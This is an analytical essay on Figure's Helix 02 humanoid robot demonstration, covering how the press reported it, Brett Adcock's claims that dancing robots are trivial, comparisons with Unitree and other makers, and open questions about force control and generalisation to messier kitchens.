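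The training data has at least two likely sources. One is teleoperation, which Figure had used for the first Helix and may have used again. The other is video of everyday tasks, which Figure had planned to use since September 2025. Figure's *Project Go-Big* named Brookfield, which owns more than 100,000 homes, as a partner for that plan. In the January announcement, Figure didn't say whether any of this video went into Helix 02.

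Training data can matter more than network design. Hu and colleagues trained three versions of the same model on 40 demonstrations per task. The version with earlier training on other kinds of robot got through 91% of the tasks on average, compared with 60% for one with only general training on images and text and 42% for one with no earlier training. Outsiders don't know what System 1 trained on, so they can't tell how much of its kitchen performance came from Helix 02's design and how much from practice with those dishes.

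Figure also didn't explain what instructions the robot received, so it may have been given one at the start or a series of them. System 2 can put behaviours in order, but its example instructions each cover only one part of the job, such as walking to the dishwasher and opening it. A timed list of instructions would make the 61 actions less impressive as planning, but not as movement.

Figure says that the robot kept track of its place in the task for minutes at a time. An open dishwasher with clean plates in it looks much like one with dirty plates, so the current camera image may not be enough to decide whether to take a plate out or leave it in. The first Helix continuously estimated how complete each behaviour was, which made it easier to chain behaviours together. Figure doesn't say whether Helix 02 still works this way or has some other form of memory.

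The announcement also omits the sizes of Systems 1 and 2 and the number of attempts behind each video.

Some of the missing information came out in September 2026, when Figure introduced the next version, Helix 2.5, and compared it with the old one. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, by the Chinese technology desk 腾讯科技, reports that Helix 02 had started from an existing vision-and-language model. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that it had also needed training data from the place where it was going to work. Both reports describe Helix 02 in general, not the dishwasher video. If the robot in the video also needed such data, Figure had collected it in the kitchen that viewers saw.

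## How the press covered the release

Coverage of Helix 02 came mainly from technology sites, blogs and newsletters, most of it within a week or so of the release. No large international news organisation appears to have reported on it. The closest outlet to a general newspaper was VnExpress, a Vietnamese news site, which published a short article by Ngo on 29 January.

Reporters relied on Figure's announcement and videos, and apparently none asked an independent roboticist about the system. Agence France-Presse had done better at CES three weeks earlier, when it asked Admoni and Rokseth about dancing robots in general.

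Most writers compared Figure's robot with another company's backflip. Comparing it with the same model three months earlier would have shown more about Figure's progress. TIME's *Robots Doing Dishes* had reported that when the Figure 03 launched in October 2025, it could load a dishwasher, but a person had to start the wash and help if the robot dropped something. In the January video, the robot starts the machine itself. It is unclear whether it could also have picked up a dropped plate, since Figure mentions error recovery without saying which errors.

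### Backflips, hands and Chinese robots

Tangermann's Futurism article, published the week of the release, opened with the many videos of robots doing backflips and throwing punches, including one of EngineAI's robot kicking the company's chief executive. Tangermann called these feats impressive but not very practical, since few people need defending from armed gangs, and welcomed the fact that Figure was not "doubling down on martial arts". The article ended with a warning about carefully staged demonstrations.

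RoboHorizon's *Figure's Helix 02 Ditches Code for a Brain* (2026) started the same way, comparing humanoids to awkward teenagers who can dance but are hopeless at chores. The trade blog was more enthusiastic than Figure, crediting the company with "solving the continuous, whole-body autonomy problem" when Figure itself had called its results early. It also repeated a report that the robot's actuators were running at only 20 to 25% of their peak speed, and concluded that the existing hardware had enormous room for improvement. Running the actuators faster would help only if the robot could still see, grasp and balance accurately at the higher speed.

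eWeek's *Figure Launches Humanoid Robot Upgrade Helix 02 for Full-Body Autonomy* (13 February 2026), by Aminu Abdullahi, mostly summarised Figure's announcement and described the company as moving away from "choreographed stunts". It closed by contrasting Figure with China, which it described as taking humanoids in a very different direction, and linked to a story about a robot combat league.

All three articles noted that Figure had used human motion data, but none mentioned that the same kind of motion tracking produces the dances. Acrobatic robots and Figure's robot differ mainly in what sends movement commands to the balance controller, but a reader could easily have concluded that they came from competing approaches to engineering.

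GeekPark, a Chinese technology outlet, more usefully divided earlier humanoids into those that danced and those that stood still and handled objects. By this measure, Helix 02 was notable for combining the two, according to the analysis, which 36Kr republished. That division is close to Figure's own argument about loco-manipulation, and it fairly describes the first Helix, which controlled only the upper body. But it oversimplifies the field as a whole, since NVIDIA's G1 had already used one tracker both to dance and to put an apple on a plate.

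In Notebookcheck's *Musk pegs Optimus better than Chinese robots* of 29 January, Daniel Zlatev compared the hands of Figure's robots with those of Tesla's Optimus. Musk had just told Tesla's investors that Optimus would be much more capable than any Chinese robot his company knew of, and had named its hands and cognition as advantages. Zlatev replied that Figure's robots, which could open a bottle cap and pick out single pills, seemed to have hands at least as good. However, he set Figure's videos against Musk's statements and included no task that both robots had tried, so his comparison shows that Figure had published more evidence about its hands, but not whose hands were better.

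Zlatev's article also corrects eWeek's picture of China. According to Notebookcheck, Chinese companies had sold about 18,000 humanoids in the previous year for more than $400 million, or roughly $22,000 each, and some of their robots could do fairly tricky handling work in factories. Tesla had not yet released Optimus. Chinese makers staged fights, but they were also working on robots for factory jobs, as EngineAI was with the T800.

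### A question about timing

The sharpest question came from a robotics newsletter at around the end of January. *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* asked whether it was surprising that the "secretive" Figure had released videos of dexterity and full-body control just as Physical Intelligence won Holson's household Olympics. It invited readers to make up their own minds, and observed drily that a company valued at $39 billion was researching how to turn off a dishwasher with its feet. (The robot actually used its foot to lift the door.)

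Physical Intelligence's results may have affected when Figure published, but there is little sign that they determined what Figure built. Physical Intelligence published on 22 December, 36 days before Figure's announcement. That was enough time to film a reply and perhaps collect some new data, but a short time to build a new whole-body control system. Figure had also shown a robot loading a dishwasher in September, before Physical Intelligence attempted Holson's list of fifteen events. None of the four hand tasks in Figure's videos is on that list. If Figure had wanted to answer Physical Intelligence directly, it would presumably have shown its robot peeling an orange, which Physical Intelligence had managed only with a tool.

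The newsletter focused more on whether the field was setting the right tests. Its author was working with NIST, the American standards agency, and others on a range of challenges for the IEEE Humanoids conference, which opens in Santa Clara on 6 December 2026. A shared set of tasks would help because, in all this coverage, each company chooses its own task and then describes how hard it was.

### What Adcock added in February

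Adcock gave longer interviews two weeks after the release. On *Moonshots EP 229* (2026), a podcast episode that Peter Diamandis and a co-host recorded at Figure's headquarters, he contrasted Figure's autonomy with the teleoperation and replayed movements that he said most competitors used in their videos. Notes on the episode, dated 11 February, also include the claim that the robot has more possible states than there are atoms in the universe.

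The calculation behind this is 360⁴⁰, which treats the robot as having 40 joints, each with 360 possible positions one degree apart. The result is about 10¹⁰², compared with the usual estimate of around 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. The arithmetic is right, although real joints can't turn through a full circle. But the same calculation for Unitree's G1, which has 29 motors, gives about 10⁷⁴, and people have trained that robot to dance with a few hours of computation on one graphics processor. The number of possible poses therefore does very little to explain why washing dishes is harder than dancing.

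Adcock gave more useful information in the other interview, on 13 February, which TBPN Digest summarized in *Brett Adcock says Figure 4 will be the 'iPhone one moment'* (2026). He identified task-specific training data as the main obstacle to a general-purpose robot. Figure planned to spend at least $100 million on data in 2026. The January articles had devoted most of their technical paragraphs to the software's three layers and the lines of code that one of them replaced. None raised the question of what data was used to train the robot to handle dishes, which was more important by Adcock's account.

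### How reporters handled the record

Reporters used the narrower of two record claims in Figure's announcement. Near the top, the company wrote that it believed the demonstration was the "longest horizon, most complex task" that a humanoid had completed autonomously. Further down, it called the behaviour "the most complex autonomous manipulation sequence demonstrated to date", without the "we believe" or the restriction to humanoids. The second claim is much broader because it also covers wheeled robots and fixed arms, but Figure gave no additional evidence for it.

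In robotics, a long-horizon task is one with many steps, where later steps depend on earlier ones. For example, the robot can't put a bowl in a cupboard until it has taken the bowl out of the dishwasher and opened the cupboard door. Such a task doesn't necessarily take a long time. Ngo's headline nevertheless included the unattributed claim that Figure's robot had completed the "longest fully autonomous task". Read literally, this is false, because a robot vacuum works on its own for much longer than four minutes. OODA Loop, a site that publishes daily news briefings, repeated the mistake when it reprinted Ngo's headline and text.

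The body of Ngo's article attributed the claim of a record to Figure, but started the quotation just after "We believe". Abdullahi made the same cut in eWeek. Without those words, a company's opinion about its own robot looks like a finding. Tangermann kept them in both the text and the line under the headline.

The Decoder was the only one of the technology news sites to question the record directly, noting that Figure had not given error rates or the number of attempts. It still described the video as a notable improvement on earlier demonstrations if the robot really had acted autonomously. That judgement seems right whether or not Figure holds any record.

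Bit Rebels' *Helix 02*, a blog article from late January, ignored the record and treated the video as a single data point. Besides asking for success rates, it raised the question of battery life, which the others had missed. The robot has to run several neural networks continuously, one of them 1,000 times a second, while powering its motors. A four-minute video can't show how long a battery would last under that load, and a household robot is less useful if it needs charging partway through a chore.

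Small changes in wording altered some of Figure's other claims. Figure had named "jumping, dancing, and yoga" as things humanoids could already do, and complained that most systems replay planned motions. Ngo replaced yoga with moving objects, so the complaint appears to cover robots that handle objects too, though many of these use cameras to correct their movements. Ngo also writes that Figure announced a shift from choreographed demonstrations towards "genuine autonomous problem-solving", but the announcement contains no such statement.

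RoboHorizon described System 2 as breaking down a command such as "Unload the dishwasher" into a series of goals. That example was its own, and the sample instructions in Figure's announcement each cover only part of the job. RoboHorizon's example implies that the robot planned the whole job from a single sentence, which Figure didn't say.

### The wrong robot and the wrong size

Some writers got the robot's name wrong, and some gave the false impression that all of Helix 02 had 10 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The clearest example of the second error came from Sergey Diakov on the website Aigazine.

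| Article | Figure's claim to a record | Name used for the robot | What had 10 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangermann | Quoted, with "We believe" | Figure 02 | Not mentioned |
| The Decoder | Attributed and questioned | Figure 03 | System 0; unclear in the summary box |
| Ngo | Stated as fact in the headline, attributed in the text | Helix 02 | Not mentioned |
| Notebookcheck | Not mentioned | F.03 in the caption | Not mentioned |
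| eWeek | Quoted, without "We believe" | None | Not mentioned |
| RoboHorizon | Not mentioned | Figure 03 | Not mentioned |
| Bit Rebels | Not mentioned | None | System 0 |
| Diakov | Attributed as "record-breaking" | None | "The model" |

Figure's own wording probably caused some of the confusion over names. In the announcement, Figure calls Helix 02 its "most capable humanoid model yet", meaning an AI model, but readers could reasonably think it meant a robot model. Figure also describes Helix 02 as unloading the dishwasher, although Helix 02 is the software and the robot does the unloading. The caption of the main video refers only to "a Figure robot". The announcement mentions the Figure 03 robot in connection with the new sensors and the box of metal parts.

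An anonymous Dailymotion uploader, like Ngo, mistakenly presented Helix 02 as Figure's latest humanoid. In the video's description, the uploader added that Figure had confirmed filming in its chief executive's kitchen, and that the robot did not use a map made in advance. Neither detail is in the announcement.

Tangermann wrote that "Figure 02" had already sorted packages, loaded a washing machine and folded laundry. The robot in the kitchen was a different model with new hands, so a reader who confuses the two models would wrongly credit all of the improvement to better software.

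Figure reports 10 million parameters only for System 0, the layer that keeps the robot balanced. Diakov introduced System 0 correctly but then wrote that "the model" had around 10 million parameters, in an article that also described Helix 02 as a single learned system for walking, grabbing and balancing. The Decoder's article assigned the number to System 0, but its summary box presented the 10-million-parameter network as if it were the whole "three-tier architecture".

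If Systems 1 and 2 are still about the size they were in the first Helix, the whole system is roughly 700 times as large as System 0. A reader who mistook System 0's size for that of the whole system would conclude that a network small enough for a cheap phone can see a kitchen, understand instructions and put away the dishes, none of which System 0 does.

### Did the robot think of using its hip?

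GeekPark said the robot spontaneously used its foot to lift the dishwasher door. Tangermann attributed that movement, and the hip bump that closed a drawer, to motion-capture data. The difference matters because a robot that invented the movement can find its own solutions to problems in a kitchen, whereas one that copied it needed somebody to anticipate the problem first.

Figure describes the two movements as examples of the robot "using the entire body as a tool" and doesn't say whether anyone had demonstrated them in training, so its text supports neither interpretation.

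Tangermann's explanation can account for part of what the robot did. System 0 learned from recordings of people, which explains why the movement looks human, and it may well have learned from them how to stand on one leg and swing the other without falling. But System 0 can't see, so System 1 had to determine that the door was down, that the hands were full and that a foot would work, perhaps with a goal from System 2 that specified the foot.

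The most likely explanation is that System 1 was trained on examples of the hip movement. Figure had taught its robots earlier skills, including loading a dishwasher, by adding new data. TBPN Digest's account of Adcock's interview emphasizes task-specific data, which suggests the same approach. In a closely similar case, Hu and colleagues trained a G1 to press a bin's pedal using an operator's demonstrations. An operator controlling a robot with a plate in each hand would naturally try using its hip.

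Figure did not say that the robot worked out for itself how to shut a door with its foot, which is further, though weak, evidence that it did not. The company advertises novelty when it can. In February 2025 it emphasized that its robots were handling groceries they had never seen before. Working out the foot movement unaided would have been a more remarkable result than 61 actions in a row, and it is hard to see why Figure would have left it out.

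Figure's engineers don't seem to have explained publicly where the robot's use of its hip and foot came from. Corey Lynch, one of the company's AI researchers, appears to have made no statement about either. The lead engineer for Helix, named only as Moritz in Sourcery's *First-Ever Full Tour of Figure's Humanoid HQ*, described how the team trains the controller in simulation to withstand disturbances. Sourcery's writer shoved the robot as hard as possible and it stayed upright. This helps to explain how a robot can push a door with one foot without falling over, but not where the behavior came from.

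Even a copied movement could involve some judgement. If the training examples included drawers closed by hand and drawers closed by hip, System 1 could have learned to use the hip only when the hands were full, and might then do the same with an unfamiliar drawer. Figure could test this by leaving the robot one free hand, or by giving it a drawer at knee height that nobody had closed with a leg during training. If the robot still used its hip in the first case, or did nothing in the second, it would be repeating a routine.

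## The claim that dancing robots are trivial

In interviews after the release, Adcock was blunter about dancing robots than Figure had been in its announcement. A widely shared remark attributed to him is that dancing robots are trivial and intelligent control is the hard part. No post or interview from January or February 2026 appears to contain those words, but his documented statements come close. He made most of them when discussing competitors, particularly Chinese ones.

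On the *Moonshots* podcast, Adcock called China Figure's main competitive threat and praised its talent. According to Lobstercast's *The Humanoid Takeover* (2026), a machine-written summary of the episode, he then said of Chinese humanoids, "We've not seen any closed-loop AI control from these systems at all", and described them as "basically doing open loop, hand-controlled operations". A machine under open-loop control carries out commands without checking the result, while one under closed-loop control measures the result and corrects itself. Adcock also claimed that no other humanoid in the world had run on a neural network for more than a minute without a break (*Moonshots EP 229*).

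Diamandis, the podcast's host, described the visit in Metatrends' *Figure’s General Purpose Robot*, which calls teleoperation, open-loop behaviour and one-minute demonstrations "not impressive". He is hardly neutral, since Adcock has taught at the annual summit that the article advertises.

Adcock gave more technical reasons in the TBPN interview of 13 February. According to TBPN Digest, he said that Unitree runs small reinforcement-learning controllers on onboard computers too weak for Helix, and that Chinese robots lack five-fingered hands, which he considers necessary for human-like dexterity. He put Figure at least a few years ahead of anything he had seen from China. He thought neural network design was no longer the main problem. Helix could already do laundry given enough laundry data, he said, but teleoperation could not supply enough, so the company planned to learn from people on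 a large scale.

Adcock has a commercial interest in this comparison, because Figure gains if investors stop being impressed by dances. Unitree was valued at $66 billion when its shares began trading in August 2026, compared with $39 billion for Figure at its last funding round. Adcock has also overstated what his own robots were doing. In February 2025 he said that a "fleet" of them was already at work for BMW. A BMW spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, until some time in March, a Figure robot at the South Carolina factory had only practised picking up and placing parts outside working hours.

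None of this makes him wrong about dancing. A fair reconstruction of his argument is:

1. A robot can dance without perceiving any objects.
2. Teaching a robot to dance has become cheap, so many companies can do it.
3. Useful work requires control that responds to objects, which is much harder.
4. Companies known for dancing robots are therefore years behind Figure.

Calling a robot's dance "trivial" also confuses two ideas, that the dance is easy to produce and that it is poor evidence of a useful robot. A dance could be very hard to produce and still be poor evidence.

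### What the Gala robots had to perceive

Humanoids from four Chinese companies appeared in the Spring Festival Gala on 16 February 2026, three days after the TBPN interview. Reuters' *Humanoid Robots Spotlighted in China's Big New Year's TV Gala* (2026) compares the new year broadcast to the Super Bowl. Unitree's G1 and H2 performed kung fu with young students from a martial arts school in Henan. Geopolitechs' *Kung Fu Robot at the 2026 Spring Festival Gala* (2026) reports that the robots did consecutive backflips on one leg, fought with staffs and imitated drunken boxing. IBTimes Australia's *China's Humanoid Robots Steal Spotlight with Dazzling Kung Fu Performance* (2026) adds that they handled swords and nunchucks and changed formation at up to 3 metres per second, and that none of them faltered.

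Most of this is consistent with the idea that a robot can dance without perceiving objects. Intelligence Age's *Inside the Robot Mind* traces the kung fu to motion capture of human experts and calls the body controller the "least cognitive layer" of the robot's brain. Brian Machado, chief executive of the robotics company Bracket Bot, made much the same point as Pathak when he told the technology newsletter Understanding AI (2026) that "the floor doesn't do anything".

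The weapons are only a partial exception. A firmly held staff behaves like a longer, heavier arm, and engineers can add its weight to the simulation. Nunchucks are harder to handle because one half swings freely, but a controller can treat the pull on the wrist as another disturbance.

The formations are harder to explain if the robots perceive nothing outside their bodies. Tracking policies can drift by 20 centimetres or so, a distance that a robot moving at 3 metres per second covers in about 0.07 seconds. A small timing error could therefore send it into its neighbour, or into a child. Unitree almost certainly measured each robot's position, using the robots' own sensors or equipment around the stage. Dancing may therefore require perception, but the robot doesn't have to recognise anything unfamiliar, and finding a known position on a known stage is much easier than finding a cup that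 someone has moved.

iTiger's *Humanoid Robots' 2026 Sprint* (2026) reports that Unitree described the show as the world's first fully autonomous martial arts performance by a group of humanoids. Understanding AI agrees that nobody was teleoperating the robots. "Autonomous" somewhat overstates what the robots did, since people had designed the routine in advance, but Adcock's "open loop" is also inaccurate. He told TBPN that Unitree uses reinforcement-learning controllers, which are normally neural networks running in a closed loop. He could more accurately have said that the feedback loop includes the robot's body but not the objects around it.

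### How dancing became cheap

The G1 Moves project showed that a beginner can now train a G1 to perform a short dance in about three hours on a workstation. Calling this "trivial" is only a mild exaggeration when the movement is a familiar kind and thousands of people have studied the robot. But this ease depends on more than a decade of work on balance and motors.

A standing robot is unstable in the same way as a broom balanced on a palm. Engineers traditionally simplified the problem by treating the robot as a single weight on top of a massless leg, a model called the linear inverted pendulum:

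horizontal acceleration = (g / h) × (x − p)

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, *h* is the height of the robot's centre of mass, *x* is its horizontal position and *p* is the point where the foot supports the robot. When the centre of mass is directly above that point, *x* equals *p* and there is no horizontal acceleration. Any offset produces an acceleration that increases the offset. For a centre of mass 0.8 metres up, *g*/*h* is about 12, and once a fall is under way the offset doubles roughly every fifth of a second. A controller running at 50 steps a second can respond about ten times in that interval.

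The formula covers only the simplest case. A flip also involves swinging limbs, a period with no support and a hard landing. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) reports that the best humanoids of 2015 fell over constantly at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency. Scott Kuindersma, who recently left Boston Dynamics after many years, told the magazine that reinforcement learning had made the pendulum model unnecessary.

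Progress in walking also required better motors. Sangbae Kim of MIT said people had tried reinforcement learning before, but with conventional motors "the robot just breaks" whenever it makes a mistake. Kim developed electric motors that give way under an impact like a spring. Their current is also closely proportional to the force they produce, so they can serve as force sensors. These motors became cheaper over the following decade, and Kim calls the hardware "the enabler" of the progress in walking. Anyone who trains a dance on a rented graphics processor and runs it on a G1 benefits from that work.

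Observers in 2020 did not find dancing robots trivial. When Boston Dynamics released a dance video that December, Hackaday's *Boston Dynamics’ Dancing Bots Beg For Your Love A La Napoleon Dynamite* (2020) described it as looking more like computer-generated film footage than real life. Progress has been quick since then. At the 2025 Gala, Unitree's robots walked stiffly and waved handkerchiefs. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing, a robot ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any human. The fastest robot the previous year took more than 20 seconds. Understanding AI, which is generally sceptical about humanoids, accepts that Unitree's dances reflect "massive progress in robotics hardware and training techniques".

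Figure's own experience also suggests that controlling a whole body is hard. In late January Adcock described the work leading to Helix 02 as "quite hard and painful" (quoted in Dan, 2026, *2026-01-31 Daily Robotics News*). He told TBPN that Figure's early neural networks had shown promise at a table, and that it was harder to build a robot that could leave the table and walk, handle objects and follow instructions at once. He might reply that the difficulty lay in combining these abilities, not in balance itself. Even so, Figure solved balance by the same method used for the dancing robots. Lifeboat Foundation's *Brett Adcock*, a set of notes on the *Moonshots* interview, calls System 0 "a fully learned reinforcement learning controller", which would also describe the small controllers that Adcock criticized Unitree for using.

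### Stairs, doors and force

The idea that useful work is much harder than dancing has the most support from researchers. For a March 2026 article, Quanta Magazine asked Kuindersma and Jonathan Hurst, cofounder of Agility Robotics, whether their companies' best-known robots could handle any set of stairs or any doorway. Hurst, whose company makes Digit, a humanoid that works in warehouses and factories, said, "Not reliably." Kuindersma said of Atlas, "I don't think it's totally solved."

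The word "any" was important in the question. Atlas and Digit can probably manage a particular staircase or door that engineers have prepared them for, but the next door may have a stiffer spring or a handle that turns the other way, and the robot has to find that out by pulling.

Pulkit Agrawal, who studies robot learning at MIT, thinks the missing ability is control of force. Most learned policies choose positions for the parts of the body, and forces follow as a side effect. Engineers have known a more direct approach for over 40 years, which is to make an arm behave as if a spring and a shock absorber connected it to its target:

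force = stiffness × (target position − actual position) − damping × speed

Kuindersma's example is a robot writing on a whiteboard. The spring should be soft towards the board, so that the marker doesn't get crushed, and stiff along it, so that the letters come out straight. Suppose the robot mistakenly aims for a point one centimetre behind the surface. With a stiffness of 100 newtons per metre, the marker presses with 1 newton, a light touch. With a stiffness of 5,000, it presses with 50 newtons, about the weight of five kilograms. A robot handling household objects can easily make an error of that size, but in a dance the same error wouldn't produce any contact force, because the hand would touch nothing.

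However, someone has to choose the right stiffness in each direction, which requires detailed knowledge of the robot, the task and the surroundings. That is realistic for a factory arm with one job, but not for a robot that might have to pick up an egg or a saucepan. Many systems avoid the problem by moving slowly. Agrawal compares this to pushing a chair with a car, which is possible if the driver creeps forward. According to Quanta Magazine, this is part of the reason Atlas "moves like molasses" when it grasps car parts but moves acrobatically when it touches only the floor. It may also be one reason Figure's robots use only a fraction of their motors' top speed.

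The researchers disagree about the remedy, and some of their views conflict with Adcock's claim that data is the main obstacle. Kuindersma said many of the signals needed for intelligent force control are missing from videos and human demonstrations. This is a problem for Figure's plan to learn from people, since a video of someone opening a jar doesn't show how hard they grip it. Carolina Parada, head of robotics at Google DeepMind, said her team was surprised by how much robots could do by moving between poses without other sensing. But she thought that even an internet-sized collection of such data would probably not be enough.

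Russ Tedrake of MIT is closer to Adcock's view. He has argued for large-scale data collection and large pretrained models, and considers today's hardware "exceptional" because people can do so much with it by remote control. Frank Park, who wrote a standard robotics textbook, wants to start again with models that learn force and acceleration directly. He calls the current vision-language-action design, in which one model turns images and words into movements, "just all wrong".

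Helix 02 partly addresses the criticism. With touch readings from the fingertips, System 1 could learn to ease off when a glass starts to slip, if enough of its training data includes touch.

### Are the dancing companies behind?

Adcock's conclusion about his competitors is the weakest part of the argument. Even if a dance shows nothing about whether a robot can handle objects, that isn't evidence that its maker can't build one that does.

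Adcock's claim about Unitree's hardware conflicts with a rule he gave on *Moonshots*: "If you can tele-operate it, you can learn it." He meant that a neural network can learn any task that a person can make the robot's body do by remote control. Both NVIDIA's researchers and Hu and colleagues had teleoperated Unitree's G1 through tasks involving objects, then trained it to do them alone. By Adcock's rule, the G1's body was good enough for these tasks. Its onboard computer may well be too weak for Helix, but that doesn't rule out a smaller network or a better computer.

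Five-fingered hands are also less essential than Adcock suggested, since Physical Intelligence's robots did most of Holson's chores with pincers, though more fingers probably help with syringes and loose pills. By his count, China has more than 150 robot companies, so he needed more evidence than he gave to say what they all lack.

At least one company from the Gala, Galbot, already had a robot doing paid work with objects. The Understanding AI article gives a first-hand account of the robot taking boxes off shelves in a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse in May 2026. It was slow, taking about 40 seconds per item, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. The company also had to retrain the robot for each new product, which it said took five minutes.

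Analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis rate Unitree much more highly than Adcock does. *China's Unitree Will Dominate Global Robotics* (Knuhtsen, Ciminelli and Rintamaki, 2026), published in June, described the G1 as "finally entering into viable deployments". In a conversation with two of the analysts, ChinaTalk argued that people keep underestimating Unitree, and that how fast it improves its designs matters more than its dancing demonstrations. The analysts also think that better AI cannot make up for poor hardware, which is nearly the opposite of Adcock's view that data is what holds robots back.

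Some evidence supports Adcock, too. A growing share of Unitree's customers are commercial users, but most of them seem to use the robots for dancing as entertainment, as an interviewer noted in ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here*. The G1 is also prone to overheating. Reyk Knuhtsen of SemiAnalysis said in July that it could work for 5 to 15 minutes before needing 10 minutes of rest. A stage routine fits well within that limit, so even a flawless one doesn't show whether the motors could handle an afternoon of housework.

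Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has claimed less for the shows than Adcock's criticism might suggest. Neither of two statements he made about them implies that a robot that can do flips can also cook. He said the aim at the Gala was to push the robots to their limits, according to iTiger's *Innovations Behind the Spring Festival Gala's Robot Performers Unveiled by Founder*. After the concert in Chengdu, he told reporters that the attention was good for the whole industry, Newsgd reported.

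Viewers often infer more ability than a demonstration shows. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Hurst said that a dancing robot arm just seems "cool", but the same dance by a humanoid can lead people to misleading assumptions. The article applies the warning to chores as well as acrobatics. A video of housework may be even more misleading, because viewers see a useful task and assume the robot can do it every day. Longer demonstrations can be less flattering. When Figure livestreamed a robot sorting packages in 2026, Futurism's *Smooth Moves* called the robot "surprisingly clunky" and noted that it only narrowly beat a human intern.

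Boston Dynamics shows that a company can move from acrobatics to industrial work. Van Houten writes in *Our robotic future* that Atlas "left the dance floor for the factory floor" in early 2026. Its first industrial jobs were planned for Hyundai's new car plant in Georgia. In January the company had announced a partnership with Google DeepMind to improve Atlas's perception, reasoning and tool use. This supports Adcock's view that dancing leaves the hardest abilities undeveloped, since the most experienced maker of acrobatic humanoids went to an AI laboratory for them. But it also suggests that such a company doesn't have to start again, because Boston Dynamics could add its partner's models to Atlas's existing body and balance controller.

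Wang agrees with Adcock about what robots still lack. At the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026, he defined the industry's "ChatGPT moment" as the point when a robot can enter an unfamiliar home or other place and do about 80% of tasks from spoken or written instructions. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Wang expected this to take two to three years at best and five or even ten at worst. At the same conference a year earlier, Wang had said it would take five years at most. He also admitted that Unitree's robots were less efficient than human workers, needed retraining for every new task and could go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters" of a movement.

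Those admissions were risky in the week of a stock market listing, which makes them more credible than a rival's criticism. Wang's definition of success is close to Adcock's. In September Adcock (2026) wrote on X that the "holy grail for robotics" was to generalise, which he explained as doing work in unseen places. The two men disagree about who is closer to achieving this. Wang has also questioned whether vision-language-action models are the best way to do it. KrASIA reported that he prefers to guide the robot with a model-generated video of the task, although this takes a lot of computing power.

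### Figure's jump into molten steel

On 30 September 2026 Figure published its own acrobatic demonstration. The company was retiring its Figure 02 robots and wanted to destroy them without exposing the design of their parts. According to Figure's *F.02 Decommission* (2026), the company asked online for ideas, and Arnold Schwarzenegger told it to melt them.

Foundries in the United States and Mexico refused to let robots with lithium-ion batteries jump into their equipment, but one in Imatra, Finland, agreed. Figure's engineers had robots practise jumping from the second floor of a building onto large airbags at the company's San Jose campus. They trained a new model in simulation, using the movements of stunt artists as a reference. In Finland the team had 24 hours and six batches of steel, each of which formed a hard crust after about 20 minutes. Figure says the robots jumped autonomously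 and that their policies kept working in heat and electromagnetic fields that made camera equipment fail.

Figure describes the stunt as motion tracking again. It was also a "short-horizon" behaviour, Figure's term in January for jumping, dancing and yoga. Figure doesn't say whether the robots could see the steel. If the crew placed each robot on a marked spot, it could have hit the steel without seeing it. The jump was easier than a backflip in one respect, because the robot didn't have to land on its feet.

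The stunt is consistent with Adcock's claim, since a company can consider acrobatics easy and still use them for publicity. A team known for household chores could train the jump, which is mild evidence that he is right about how little effort acrobatics take. But it is hard to fault Unitree for putting on shows when Figure made a film with Schwarzenegger, had the melted robots machined into souvenirs and offered them for sale on the same page.

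## Doubts about messier homes

After watching the dishwasher video, Tangermann wrote that it remained to be seen how the robot would do in a different and perhaps "far messier" kitchen. Tangermann also warned that companies film robots on a "carefully set-up and controlled stage" and use the videos to suggest that the robots will cope with unpredictable places. The Decoder objected that the error rate and number of attempts were missing, that nobody knew how the robot would handle another layout, and that the dishes were plastic.

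Both outlets questioned how much one success in one kitchen shows about other kitchens, though neither accused Figure of faking anything. Adcock partly agreed, since he considered training data the main obstacle to a general-purpose robot, according to TBPN Digest.

### Whose kitchen it was

The claim that Figure filmed the video in Adcock's own kitchen seems to come only from the Dailymotion uploader, who doesn't say where or when Figure confirmed it.

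The uploader may have confused two videos. Digital Trends reported that in July 2025 Adcock posted footage of a Figure 02 loading a washing machine, with the words "Here's a F.02 in my home". The claim about the kitchen could still be true, but it needs a better source.

Figure's engineers could record as much training data as they needed in the chief executive's kitchen, so the fact that it was in a real home matters less than it seems to. Figure didn't say whether the robot had trained in that room, but later reports that Helix 02 needed data from wherever it was going to work suggest that it had.

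The uploader's other claim, that the robot used no map made in advance, doesn't settle this either. A network trained in a room for long enough can learn where things are without a map.

### What a policy can learn from one room

Training adjusts a policy until its movements match the examples, using whatever cues in the camera images work. If the dishwasher is always just to the left of the sink, the policy can find it by locating the sink, and it will walk to the wrong place in a kitchen where the two are reversed. If the sun always comes through the same window, the policy may find the rim of a white plate by its shadow, which moves when someone turns on a lamp. If every bowl is the same size, the policy can close the fingers to a fixed width without learning anything about bowls in general.

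These shortcuts cause no mistakes in the original kitchen, so a video filmed there can't reveal them. Engineers discourage them by varying the training examples, for the same reason they vary friction in simulation. Figure could also have easily tested for them by moving the crockery to different cupboards or buying another set.

Mess also makes things harder by changing the job itself. If the counter is full, the robot has to clear space before it can put the bowls down. It may also have to keep a wooden chopping board or cast-iron pan mixed in with the dirty dishes out of the dishwasher. Toyota Research Institute made a related point years before Figure's video. A robot needs to understand much more about objects to load a dishwasher than to pick them up and drop them elsewhere, which it can do without knowing whether it is holding a coffee mug or a plush toy.

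According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have seen before but are highly likely to fail at anything else. The encouraging exception was a newer Physical Intelligence model, π0.7, which "nearly loaded" a sweet potato into an air fryer without training for that task.

Nikita Rudin, chief executive of Flexion Robotics, had made the same criticism of robot videos in general on 8 January, before Figure's came out. According to a summary of The TWIML AI Podcast's *Intelligent Robots in 2026* (2026), he argued that they involve either teleoperation or a lot of data from controlled settings that doesn't carry over to real ones. Rudin favours a more modular design than Figure's, so he had a stake in the argument.

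### Glass, water and touch

Plastic dishes are light and hard to break, which makes them easier to handle in ways that a short calculation can show. To hold a plate between a thumb and a finger, a robot has to squeeze with at least this force:

grip force = weight / (2 × friction coefficient)

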